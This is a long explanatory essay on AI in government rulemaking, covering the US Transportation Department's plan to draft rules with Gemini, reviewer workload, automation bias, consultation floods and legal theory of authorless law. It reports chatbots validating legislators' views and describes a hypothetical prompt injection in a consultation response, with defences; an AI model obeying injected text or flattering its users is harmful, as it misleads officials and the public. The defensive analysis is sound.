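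Reviewers may also have nothing to check. In 2025 staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They adopted its answers wholesale and ended more than 1,400 grants, according to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026). For a study of the plastics industry's influence on cities, ChatGPT's entire analysis was "#DEI". The staff don't seem to have wanted evidence, but a reviewer who did would have found none in that label.

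South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 because at least six of the 67 sources in its bibliography did not exist, as iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports. Looking up the sources would have exposed the problem within an afternoon, but apparently nobody checked them. The communications minister admitted that his department had failed to spot the false references before publishing the draft, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026).

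Reviewers may also have a formal power to reject a draft that they cannot use in practice. For example, an official who receives a finished draft two days before a deadline may be able to correct it but not send it back.

### The US plan to draft rules with Gemini

The US Department of Transportation's plan to draft regulations with Google's Gemini could put many reviewers in that position. ProPublica revealed the details in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six staff members. The department's rules cover aircraft safety, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

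At a meeting that month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office, in 30 days. According to the meeting notes, he said, "We don't even need a very good rule" and "We want good enough."

More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. The presenter seems to have given no measurements to support that estimate, which depends on what counts as work. The presenter had Gemini produce a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency explains a planned rule to the public. One employee recalled that it appeared to lack the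 text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. A draft like that could contain 90 per cent of the expected pages without any of the proposed legal text.

Three attendees said the presenter showed little concern about false statements in the drafts because staff would deal with them. One employee took this to mean that their job would be to proofread the machine's output. A proofreader can correct a wrong date, but doesn't usually judge whether a pipeline rule rests on a mistaken view of how pipes fail.

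Staff objected that writing rules requires knowledge of the subject, existing regulations and case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since the start of Trump's second term. The people best able to notice a bad draft may have left. Other experts who spoke to ProPublica thought Gemini could save time as a research assistant with plenty of supervision.

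The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment, so its position is known mainly from the meeting notes and what employees remember. It had already used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule, which had not yet been published in January.

In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued an AI policy with high-level directives for its internal use of AI, which all its branches must follow. By then the criticism had spread beyond one department. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials warned that courts might overturn rules written with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). It remains unclear how many rules the Department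 of Transportation has drafted with Gemini, or how long anyone spent reviewing them.

### More drafts than anyone can read

An employee using a chatbot to write one draft every 20 minutes could produce 24 drafts in an eight-hour day. If a proper review takes 10 hours, those drafts would need 240 hours of review, and keeping up would take 30 full-time reviewers. The assumed 10 hours is generous for a short technical rule but probably far too low for an aircraft safety rule.

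If 24 drafts arrived each day, an office with ten reviewers could review only eight of them. After 20 working days, 320 drafts would be waiting, and clearing them would take another 40 working days even if no new ones arrived. The office could avoid the queue by spending only 3 hours and 20 minutes on each draft, but no one could tell from the finished rules that the reviews had been shortened.

Zerzan's 30 days would leave ample time to review a single rule that took 20 minutes to draft, but review becomes difficult when an agency drafts many rules this way at once. Nobody has proposed issuing 24 transport rules a day, though Zerzan also told the meeting, "We're flooding the zone." The months that drafting used to take limited how much reviewers had to read, so an agency that drafts rules in minutes has to set a limit deliberately.

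### What the experts checked in Consult

The UK's Consult tool shows how a little human checking can cover a lot of material. Experts spent 22 hours on checks for the water review's 50,000 responses, or about 1.6 seconds per response, which was far too little time to read them all. According to the Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, the evaluation compared the tool's themes with those of human reviewers on a sample of responses. Policy experts separately read each of the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups.

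The responses were also less varied than the total suggests. About 96 per cent came through four campaigns, one of which used a single template for all 970 of its responses. Only 1,605 people or organisations replied through the official website. It seems sensible to have a machine sort the campaign replies so that experts can spend their time reading the detailed submissions.

The accuracy figures need more care. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. That comparison flatters the tool, because it had two chances to find a match and the groups had one. Suppose a tool matched each group only 55 per cent of the time, independently. It would match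 at least one of them

1 − 0.45² ≈ 80 per cent of the time.

A tool no more consistent than the experts could therefore have scored nearly as well. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison. They run from 0 to 1 and fall when a tool assigns a wrong theme or misses a right one. If Consult gives a response themes A and B and a reviewer gives it A, B and C, the score is 0.8. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. Consult was at least as consistent with the experts as they were with each other, which is a good result for a task where people often disagree.

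In a larger test, described in Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), the government team that built the tool had 125 people review its themes for 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. In the main phase, the reviewers left the themes unchanged for 73 per cent of responses. When two people reviewed the same response in an earlier phase, their final themes were identical 65 per cent of the time.

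But the reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own, so a reviewer who clicked "save" without reading would have counted as agreeing with the tool. The design also makes Consult look closer to the reviewers than they are to each other. If two reviewers each independently left 73 per cent of Consult's answers unchanged, they would both leave the same answer unchanged only about 53 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 65 per cent, which suggests that they often objected to the same answers and were therefore reading them, although the two phases are not strictly comparable.

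Other evidence also suggests that reviewers paid attention. They took longer over long responses, and they added about 19,000 themes but removed only 6,500, so they noticed the tool's omissions as well as its errors. The median review still took only 19 seconds, a pace at which 22 hours is enough for about 4,000 answers. People can check that quickly whether a short comment mentions the cost of travel, but checking a legislative clause takes longer.

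The UK's Department for Transport first compared a similar tool with people who had not seen its output, then let reviewers see and amend the output. Any government that wants to know how accurate its system is should do the same, because only the blind comparison shows what reviewers would have decided without the tool's suggestion. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, Consult isn't accepting new consultations, and its developers plan a wider release in 2027.

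### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes accepting something false the AI produced from failing to notice a problem the AI missed. In the water bill, a reviewer might accept a citation to a section that doesn't exist, or fail to notice that the bill has no provision for an empty reservoir.

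In the experiment closest to legal drafting, Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant to check debt cases. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. The assistant indicated whether a case met each legal requirement and highlighted the passages it had relied on in the original documents.

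Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across requirements, and about a quarter faster. The counts below, derived from the published rates, show how many defective cases each group caught.

| If noticed, the defect should have | Reviews of such cases | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the case | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Reduced the sum awarded | 18 | 11 | 17 |
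| Required an amendment | 44 | 38 | 39 |

This is good news for AI as a reviewer's assistant, though there were few serious defects. Students with AI caught most of its mistakes, but followed some of its wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right. When the defect was a gap in the record of who had owned the debt, both groups caught only three out of six.

These students had advantages that a ministry might not give its reviewers. They had more than twice the court's time, a list of exactly what to check, and a file that contained the answer to each question. The official reviewing the water bill cannot look up whether "dry year" should mean 60 or 75 per cent of normal rainfall, and her list may not include the fishing village.

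The highlighted passages probably mattered a lot. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting parts of a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. They also cite evidence that explanations without sources can make people rely more on wrong recommendations. A drafting system should therefore show the reviewer the original instruction and the existing law beside each clause, rather than a paragraph explaining why the clause is sound. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues apply the same idea to consultations by attaching an exact quotation to every point their system extracts.

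Experiments on other tasks suggest that what reviewers catch depends heavily on who they are and the conditions they work under. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification, saw an AI's advice, and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer 9.0 per cent of the time, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so 3.9 per cent of the time. This design can't detect the harder failure, in which no human or machine raises the problem.

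The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If drafting software lets a lawyer approve a clause with one click but requires her to fill in a form to reject it, she will probably approve some clauses that she would otherwise have rejected.

One could object that these participants had little reason to care, and *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) partly supports this. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not, and the bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Legislative drafters are experts doing their own jobs, so they may resist it better than online volunteers. But a drafter who has to clear 24 documents by Friday has an incentive to rush, much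 like a worker paid by the task.

Labelling a text as machine-written can make reviewers harsher without helping them find errors. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* describes experiments in which people judged identical passages from German theses and preferred the ones labelled as human work, even when the labels were false.

### Human drafts get through too

Supporters of AI drafting can rightly reply that people also write bad rules and other people approve them. Los Angeles granted all 92 of those requests without any AI in its review, and everyone who read Estonia's gambling bill overlooked the missing games. If an AI system makes fewer mistakes than a tired official, requiring a perfect review of its drafts but not of the official's could leave the public with worse law.

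The argument works for a single draft but can fail for the law as a whole. Suppose people write 100 rules a year, four have a serious error, and reviewers catch half of these, so two bad rules take effect. Then suppose an AI system makes serious errors half as often, but the agency uses it to issue 400 rules. Eight contain errors, and if reviewers catch half, four take effect. But the same number of reviewers would have only a quarter as much time for each rule. If they therefore catch only a quarter of the errors, six bad rules take effect, three times as many as before, even though the system makes errors less often.

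Human drafting also includes some checking that nobody records as review. A drafter who spends a week on a clause has usually looked up the old law and asked the ministry what it meant, and a reviewer can later ask her why she chose a word. A model can also give a reason when asked, but it may have made that reason up on the spot. Ten hours of review after a week of human drafting are therefore not equivalent to ten hours after 20 minutes with Gemini.

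The fair test compares complete processes by counting the serious errors that remain after review and the total hours spent. If the AI process does better at the volume the agency intends to run, the agency should use it. Poor review of human drafts is a good reason to improve review of all drafts, for example by giving reviewers assistants like the one in Los Angeles.

### Better ways to use reviewers' time

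An agency should accept only as many drafts as its reviewers can handle. It should set the limit in hours of review time, since officials could get around a limit on documents by merging five rules into one. Without some limit, the other remedies will fail as the queue grows. Managers can still raise the number of drafts by declaring that a review takes only two hours.

An office can test whether two hours of review is enough by planting errors in drafts. Suppose it plants 20 mistakes in a batch and its reviewers find 12, or 60 per cent, along with nine real mistakes. If the real ones are about as hard to spot, there were probably 15 in total, and six remain. That estimate will be too low if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the real ones, for example if they are wrong dates rather than missing duties. Planting errors also gives reviewers a reason to look, because they know there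 is something to find. The office must keep a register of planted errors and block each draft until somebody has removed them all, so that none becomes law.

A drafter could write her own draft of the most important clauses from the ministers' answers before she sees the AI's version. If she measures the water release at the border and the AI measures it at the dam, comparing the drafts reveals a choice that someone reading only one might not notice. Writing first avoids automation bias, because she has no AI output to accept. But it takes up much of the time that AI was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for clauses that decide who gets water or money, and for a random sample of the rest. It can't catch mistakes in the ministers' answers, because both drafts would repeat them.

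**Reviewers should check the choices before the wording.** Consult's normal procedure already lets the policy team add, change or delete possible themes before the tool sorts the responses. Four government experts did this in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, according to the *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026). The ministers in the water talks do the same when they answer the drafting system's list of gaps before it writes the bill. Twelve choices at 15 minutes each would take three hours, and changing an answer at that stage requires almost no work.

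This is probably the best use of a minister's limited time, because it puts the policy in front of the person who has to answer for it. It would not have caught the error in Estonia's gambling bill, because parliament had made the right choice but the wording failed to carry it out. A lawyer still has to compare the finished clauses with the ministers' answers. The list must also allow for choices that nobody has thought of. In the disability consultation, reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of responses as fitting none of the approved themes, and a drafting system needs a similar option.

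Rules should take effect only after a delay, so that people outside the government can find what its own reviewers missed. On 29 May 2026 the US Department of Energy issued a rule that would have made many of its regulations expire after a year unless it renewed them. The department expected little opposition and planned for the rule to take effect on 13 July, but it allowed a month for comments and promised to withdraw the rule if it received significant objections. It received such objections and withdrew the rule on 9 July, as National Law Review's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* reports. AI had no reported part in the case. The department can still pursue the same policy through the ordinary, slower procedure.

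The promise to withdraw mattered as much as the month's delay, because without it objections would have had no certain effect. Agencies can also leave the public out altogether. In March 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Simon (2026) that the Department of Transportation was about to finalize changes to its civil rights rules without inviting comments.

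Waiting periods also depend on somebody having time to read the rules. If an agency publishes 24 rules on one day, neither its own staff nor a small irrigation district can study them all in a month, so the limit on volume has to protect outside readers as well. Some rules can't wait, because a rule about August water is useless in October. The water minister could issue an emergency rule at once if it expires when the season ends and goes through the full review before anyone renews it.

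## Manipulation by outsiders, vendors and the model itself

Most of the errors so far have been accidents. But the water bill moves 70 million between three regions every dry year, so some people would profit from certain errors. Outsiders can try to influence the bill through consultation responses, documents that the drafting system retrieves, and messages from their own agents. The vendor controls the instructions that come with the model and the timing of updates. The model may also have a slant from its training data that nobody chose.

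### Flooded consultations

Fake consultation responses predate today's chatbots. In 2017 the US communications regulator received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for broadband companies. An official investigation found that 18 million were fake and that a broadband industry campaign had paid for millions of them, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

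Faking a number can be even easier. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the US government's consultation website, could claim that the comment represented up to 999,999 people. The site added the claimed number to its public comment count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report that they tested this on one proposal and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal, which had actually received about 164,000.

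UK officials discarded 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping as the work of bots. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) says these responses gave combinations of answers that the online form did not allow, often in identical words and from a few internet addresses. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* reports that all but two of them opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while 79.6 per cent of the remaining responses were in favour. If everyone answered that question, counting the bots would have cut support to about 19 per cent. IBTimes UK calls the bots AI, but the government mentions only automated programs, and sending one answer thousands of times doesn't require a language model.

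A language model can word every response differently, which makes this kind of detection harder. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, warns that AI is making near-duplicate comments harder for the tax authority to identify. The authority has no policy on mass or AI-assisted comments, but a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives (2026) would require every agency to adopt one.

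Showing that AI has changed a decision is harder. In June 2025 Southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 against charging fees on gas heaters. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees had arrived through CiviClick, a campaigning platform that advertises its use of AI. Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that the consultant behind the campaign said CiviClick made "the ultimate difference". But the consultant said this in a sponsored interview, and CiviClick's chief executive denies that AI wrote the emails.

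Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency asked about 175 of the apparent senders whether they had sent the emails. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. Even if those five were typical, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. An opinion column, the Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), nevertheless calls the whole flood of comments fake. It also describes a Bay Area campaign in which 10 residents said that emails sent in their names were forgeries, and this is good evidence of stolen identities, though on a small scale.

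In 2026, Philip Morris campaigned against stricter EU tobacco rules with posters in tobacco shops that sent customers to an online tool. The tool asked multiple-choice questions and offered to write a response with AI. It had about 50 ready-made answers, almost all against stricter rules, according to *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026). According to a Dutch parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (Synhaeve, 2026), British American Tobacco uses a similar tool.

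Dutch journalists ran about 65,000 of the 80,000 responses through an AI detector. According to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, the detector rated about 30 per cent of them, and 71 per cent of the Dutch ones, as AI-written. Torbidoni quotes an overall figure of 35 per cent. DutchNews also reports that people in the Netherlands sent more than 700 texts generated by the tool, but 71 per cent of the 786 Dutch responses is only about 560. Either the detector missed at least 140 texts, perhaps because users had rewritten them, or one of the figures is wrong.

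Philip Morris says users could edit their text and decide whether to send it. If so, the main objection is that the tool helped only one side. The Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded the company, but for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*.

Officials can also be too quick to suspect coordinated interference. The European Commission suspected it in an earlier consultation on tobacco tax, including fake submissions in the names of health experts, according to Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback*. The Critic reports that a campaign website, Clearing the Air, analysed the responses and found no sign of bots. The consultancy that runs the website receives money from a group that lobbies against "paternalistic" regulation, according to Tobacco Tactics'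 *Consumer Choice Center*. This funding is a good reason for someone else to repeat the analysis, but it doesn't show that the analysis is wrong.

### What verification costs

The usual remedy is to verify who is responding. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School, suggested to Stokel-Walker that each citizen should get to say one thing. This would stop bots and forged names, but not the Philip Morris campaign, whose users were apparently real citizens.

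Verification also keeps out some people with a genuine interest. Suppose 10,000 people would respond to the water bill, including 600 seasonal farm workers. An identity check deters half the workers, who may fear trouble with their employers, and 5 per cent of everyone else. The workers' share of the responses falls from 6 per cent to about 3. Planning Magazine describes gentler options, such as asking only for a postcode, or checking people's identities and then letting them comment anonymously. But a postcode is easy to fake, and people who comment anonymously after a check have to trust whoever holds the list of names.

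A California bill, SB 1159, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. But a farm worker who writes poor English might use a chatbot to explain sensible objections, and a detector can't distinguish her comment from one generated by a paid campaign.

Officials could remove much of the incentive to flood a consultation by not counting the responses. They would read them for facts and arguments, so 20,000 copies of one argument would have no more weight than one. If ministers want to know how many people support the bill, they can survey a random sample of 1,000, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. A survey takes money and time, and most people surveyed will know less about the river than those who chose to respond. Campaigners may also object that numbers are the only influence they have.

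### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Agencies increasingly use AI to read public comments. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, according to SEJ, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments. Any member of the public can therefore write text that reaches a model.

Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. It can work because a language model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text, with no completely reliable way to tell them apart. Suppose officials ask a model to summarise 5,000 responses to the water bill, and one response contains an instruction to report that most farmers oppose the bill. The model may follow that instruction as if an official had written it.

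The sentence could also appear in an old report that the drafting system retrieves, or in a message from Upland's agent. The possible damage depends on what the system can do. A program that only summarises can mislead an official, while an agent that can send offers might reveal Lowland's position. Hidden instructions worked in Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition, but the target was a small model from 2024, so the result doesn't show how often an injection would succeed against a ministry's current system.

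The best protection is to keep instructions separate from evidence. A model with no tools reads one consultation response at a time and fills in a form with the writer's position, reasons and exact quotations. An ordinary program checks that the quotations appear in the response and then tallies the forms. A hostile response may still be misclassified, but it can't change how the system classifies any other response. Testers can confirm this by adding hostile responses to an old consultation and checking that the other classifications stay the same.

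Reading responses separately need not be expensive, since the Consult run on the water review cost about half a penny per response. The bigger drawback is lost meaning. A response arguing that the region needs fewer orchards, not more water, may not fit a form about support for the bill. A comment box would preserve the argument but could also pass a hostile instruction to the next model, so a person should read whatever goes into it.

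### Small changes that favour one interest

Outsiders can also influence a bill openly, by proposing amendments. One form of this is microlegislation, small changes of wording that benefit one interest and that few others are likely to notice. Suppose an amendment to the water bill gives priority to "users who held a licence for over two million cubic metres before 2019". Only one company, a water bottler, held such a licence, though the wording looks like a technical rule about established users. If the bottler takes 4 of the 40 million cubic metres intended for Lowland, Lowland pays about 5.5 million for water it doesn't receive.

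Lobbyists didn't need AI to write amendments like this, but AI could let them try far more. A model could generate many versions of a definition and estimate who would gain from each. The loophole experiment by Liu, Mou and colleagues suggests that such a search could work, because most of their model's success came from making many attempts. Reviewers would then have to be almost perfect. If they have a 90 per cent chance of noticing each disguised amendment, their chance of noticing all of 20 is

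0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent.

The Vermont legislator Monique Priestley told McQue that policy staff worry about lobbyists giving committees AI-drafted text that could become law without a legislative lawyer's review, but she knew of no case where this had happened. Where only members can propose amendments, a lobbyist also has to persuade a member to propose each one.

A drafting office could check each amendment against public registers of companies, land and water licences to count who would gain. If only one company would, the member who proposed the amendment should have to explain why. Some narrow provisions are proper, such as one protecting the only hospital on a river, so the check should not trigger an automatic ban. It will also miss beneficiaries who appear in no register.

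### AI as a lobbyist

Lobbyists can also try to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how well AI does this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

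| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still beat them. About eight hours of coaching with the AI brought no statistically significant improvement. Its advantage disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Without that restriction, it replied almost instantly, averaged 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the restriction.

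Persuasion depended more on the total number of claims than on the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A temporary effect can still shape the law, because a legislature may vote before opinions shift back, and the law remains in force afterward.

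The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Legislators have staff, parties and opposing lobbyists, and often know the people who lobby them, so the study is better evidence about campaigns aimed at the public than about private lobbying. In the week before the vote on the water bill, an interest group could hold thousands of individual conversations with voters, who might then send emails they sincerely believe in. Verifying the senders' identities would reveal nothing wrong. But an irrigation district that can't afford lobbyists could use the same method. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point about small charities.

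A committee could copy the restriction that worked by limiting each submission to two pages and requiring a source for every factual claim, so that its staff could check the claims. But the experiment restricted length and speed together, so a page limit alone may be less effective. The limit would also hinder an engineer who needs twenty pages to explain why a dam might crack.

### Depending on a supplier

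Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A supplier of drafting software would have similar power. Suppose the national legislature uses a commercial model to draft a bill making AI companies liable for their products' mistakes. The supplier could tell the model to suggest wide exemptions, using a system instruction that the model reads before every request and the official may never see. The supplier might also weaken the bill unintentionally, if a general instruction to avoid controversy led the model to propose weaker liability for everyone.

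A government can require its suppliers to publish their system instructions, but this would also help people who want to get around those instructions, and it would not reveal biases from training. Testers should therefore give the model pairs of requests that differ only in the industry, such as liability rules for AI companies and for makers of medical devices, and compare the exemptions it proposes. A rival company's model could provide a second draft, but rivals may share an interest in light regulation of AI. A person should write the first draft of any bill about the AI industry.

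A supplier's business can also influence what its software looks for. Vulcan's tools helped Virginia find regulations to cut, and McQue reports that a South Carolina political group has talked to the company about rewriting that state's rules. Software sold mainly to find rules to delete may do little to show officials where a rule is missing.

The public often can't tell how much a government depends on one company. FiscalNote's software tracks bills, helps draft them and forecasts their chances of passing. The company claims clients in all three branches of the US federal government but has not disclosed which bodies use it, according to McQue. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School, told Stokel-Walker that she worries about outages, sudden model changes and suppliers' bargaining power. To reduce its dependence, a parliament can store its instructions and test cases in a form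 that works with any model and keep a second supplier ready, though it then has to pay for and test two systems.

The European Parliament is developing its own system, the EPGenAI Hub, to handle confidential material on its internal computers, while ChatGPT, Claude and Llama remain available for less sensitive tasks, according to TechCentral.ie. If a drafter gives a commercial service an unpublished tax clause, the Parliament has to trust the company not to keep, read or lose it. With an internal system, the clause stays on the Parliament's computers, and the Parliament decides when to change the model.

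A parliament that runs its own system must pay for computers and specialist staff, and may have to use a weaker model than the best commercial one. If it starts with a company's model, its system will inherit any slant from that company's training. The governing majority could also add hidden instructions as easily as a company could, so opposition parties need the right to inspect an internal system too.

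Updates are a problem even if everyone is honest. Suppose the model that drafts the water bill counts two weeks' notice from the day Lowland sends it, but an update makes it count from the day Upland receives the notice. Amendments drafted after the update would conflict with the rest of the bill. Keeping the same model version for the life of a bill prevents this. But the old version keeps its known faults and may be easier to attack, and a commercial supplier may withdraw it before the bill passes. If the parliament has to change versions, it should first run the bill's test cases on both and have a drafter examine every difference.

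### Slants, flattery and shared mistakes

Ricaud and Galushko found in their experiment with draft constitutions that models differ in what they put into legal text even when nobody tries to influence them. A parliament that chooses a supplier may therefore also choose what its first drafts emphasise. Using several models would reveal some slants, but not those the models share. The experiment does not show whether a model would favour one party's position on a water bill.

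Shared slants may come partly from the models' training data. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that models trained on existing laws could make new laws conform to past practice. If Lowland's villages have always shared water by unwritten custom, a model that learned mostly from other countries' statutes may propose licences instead. Interest groups might also try to influence future models by publishing large amounts of favourable material. *Big Tobacco May Be Influencing AI-Generated Content Online*, by the anti-tobacco campaign group STOP, predicts that the tobacco industry will do this, but does not measure the effect on any model.

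Chatbots may also tell legislators what they want to hear. Priestley told McQue that chatbots tend to validate their users' opinions, and that legislators often seek support for something they already want to pass. In Blair-Stanek and colleagues' tests, Claude 4 was more inclined to accept a tax strategy when given an expert's supporting analysis, but that is agreement with an argument rather than flattery of the user.

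Officials can measure flattery by giving a model the same bill twice, once as the minister's proposal and once as the opposition's, and comparing the faults it finds. If it finds eight faults in the opposition's version and three in the minister's, they should remove the names before asking for advice. They could also ask for the strongest objections, but a model will usually produce some even when the bill is sound, so someone has to spend time rejecting the bad ones.

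A mistake has wider effects when many legislatures use the same model. Suppose 20 legislatures each draft a drought law, and any model has a 1 per cent chance of leaving out an exception for hospitals. If they use different models that fail independently, the chance that at least one law has the gap is about 18 per cent, but all 20 are extremely unlikely to have it. If they all use one model that always makes the same choice, the chance of a gap is 1 per cent, but if it occurs, every law has it. The expected number of faulty laws is the same in both cases.

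The shared gap is harder to find because a drafter who compares her bill with the laws of neighbouring jurisdictions will see the same omission in them and may take it for normal practice.

Using several models makes this less likely, but it adds fees and produces more disagreements to resolve. The drafting office should not settle those disagreements by majority vote, because if two models leave out the hospitals and a third includes them, the third model's answer is probably the one worth reading.

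## Whether lawmaking power can be delegated to a machine

People might still object to letting a drafting system make law even if it passed every test described so far. Some would say that words no person composed cannot be law. Others would say that a legislature has no right to let a machine decide, or that it shouldn't even if it has the right. These objections need separate answers, because a text can be valid law even if adopting it was a mistake, and a constitution can permit things that a sensible legislature would refuse.

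### Law without an author

In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire ordinance adopted by the city's 35-member council. He had typed 49 words and received a full text, with justifications, within seconds. He had kept ChatGPT's role secret because he thought the council would otherwise have refused even to vote on the ordinance.

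The ordinance is now part of the city's law. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) argues that a common view in legal philosophy has trouble explaining how. The view is that law is an artefact, something people make on purpose. Joseph Raz, for example, held that a lawmaker creates law only through an act that expresses an intention to create that very law. On this view, a text that nobody intended as law is not law, even if it looks like a statute.

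The next and weakest step in Rabanos and Spaić's argument is that language models have no intentions. They accept that models can write text hardly distinguishable from human legislation, but they see no sign of mental states behind it. Their evidence comes mostly from the time of GPT-4, and part of it is a review of whether AI systems are conscious, which is a different question. Some philosophers define intentions by their role in an agent's plans, and by that definition a current AI agent that pursues a goal for hours might well have intentions.

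If law needs an author's intention and ChatGPT has none, the ordinance ChatGPT wrote for Porto Alegre isn't law. Rabanos and Spaić find that hard to believe, so they consider whether the model's intention could be derived from a person's, or whether law doesn't need an author's intention.

To test the idea of borrowing, they distinguish the intentions to make some law, to make a law with particular content, and to change how people behave. When Rosário typed his prompt, he intended to make some law and to change how people behave. But he did not choose the words, so nobody intended the law's particular content. If a future system made laws without any prompt, there would be no human intention to borrow.

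Rabanos and Spaić therefore give up the requirement. They draw on philosophers who say that an artefact's function can come from how people use it, whatever its maker intended. They also draw on Karl Olivecrona, who thought that a text works as law once it has gone through the proper formalities and been labelled "law", even if it expresses no one's will.

Rabanos and Spaić end with a thought experiment. A tribe with no formal rules finds a book of instructions and decides at a meeting to live by it. The chief uses the book to settle disputes, and children learn from it how to behave. Then a member discovers that the book was produced by a thousand cats jumping on typewriters, with a person copying out whatever made sense. He announces that the tribe has no law. Rabanos and Spaić think he is wrong, since the book still serves the same purposes as before. They conclude that a language model's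 output can be law too, provided people use it as law.

### The intention of those who adopt the text

A defender of the traditional view can reply that the body adopting the text supplies the intention. The cats did not intend to make law, but the tribe met and decided that the book would be its law, just as the council in Porto Alegre decided that Rosário's text would be an ordinance.

The story would lack that intention only if the tribe drifted into following the book without ever deciding to. But the rules would then be custom, and most legal philosophers already accept that custom can arise without anyone intending to create it, so the story would show little about legislation.

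Rabanos and Spaić discuss a similar idea from the philosopher Francesca Poggi, who thinks that a legislature can intend to approve a text but not one particular meaning of it. When the legislature votes on the water bill, one member may think the two weeks' notice runs from the day Lowland sends it, and another from the day Upland receives it. Both intend to pass the clause, but they share no intention about the date the notice period starts. On Poggi's account, the shared intention to approve the text is enough to make it law.

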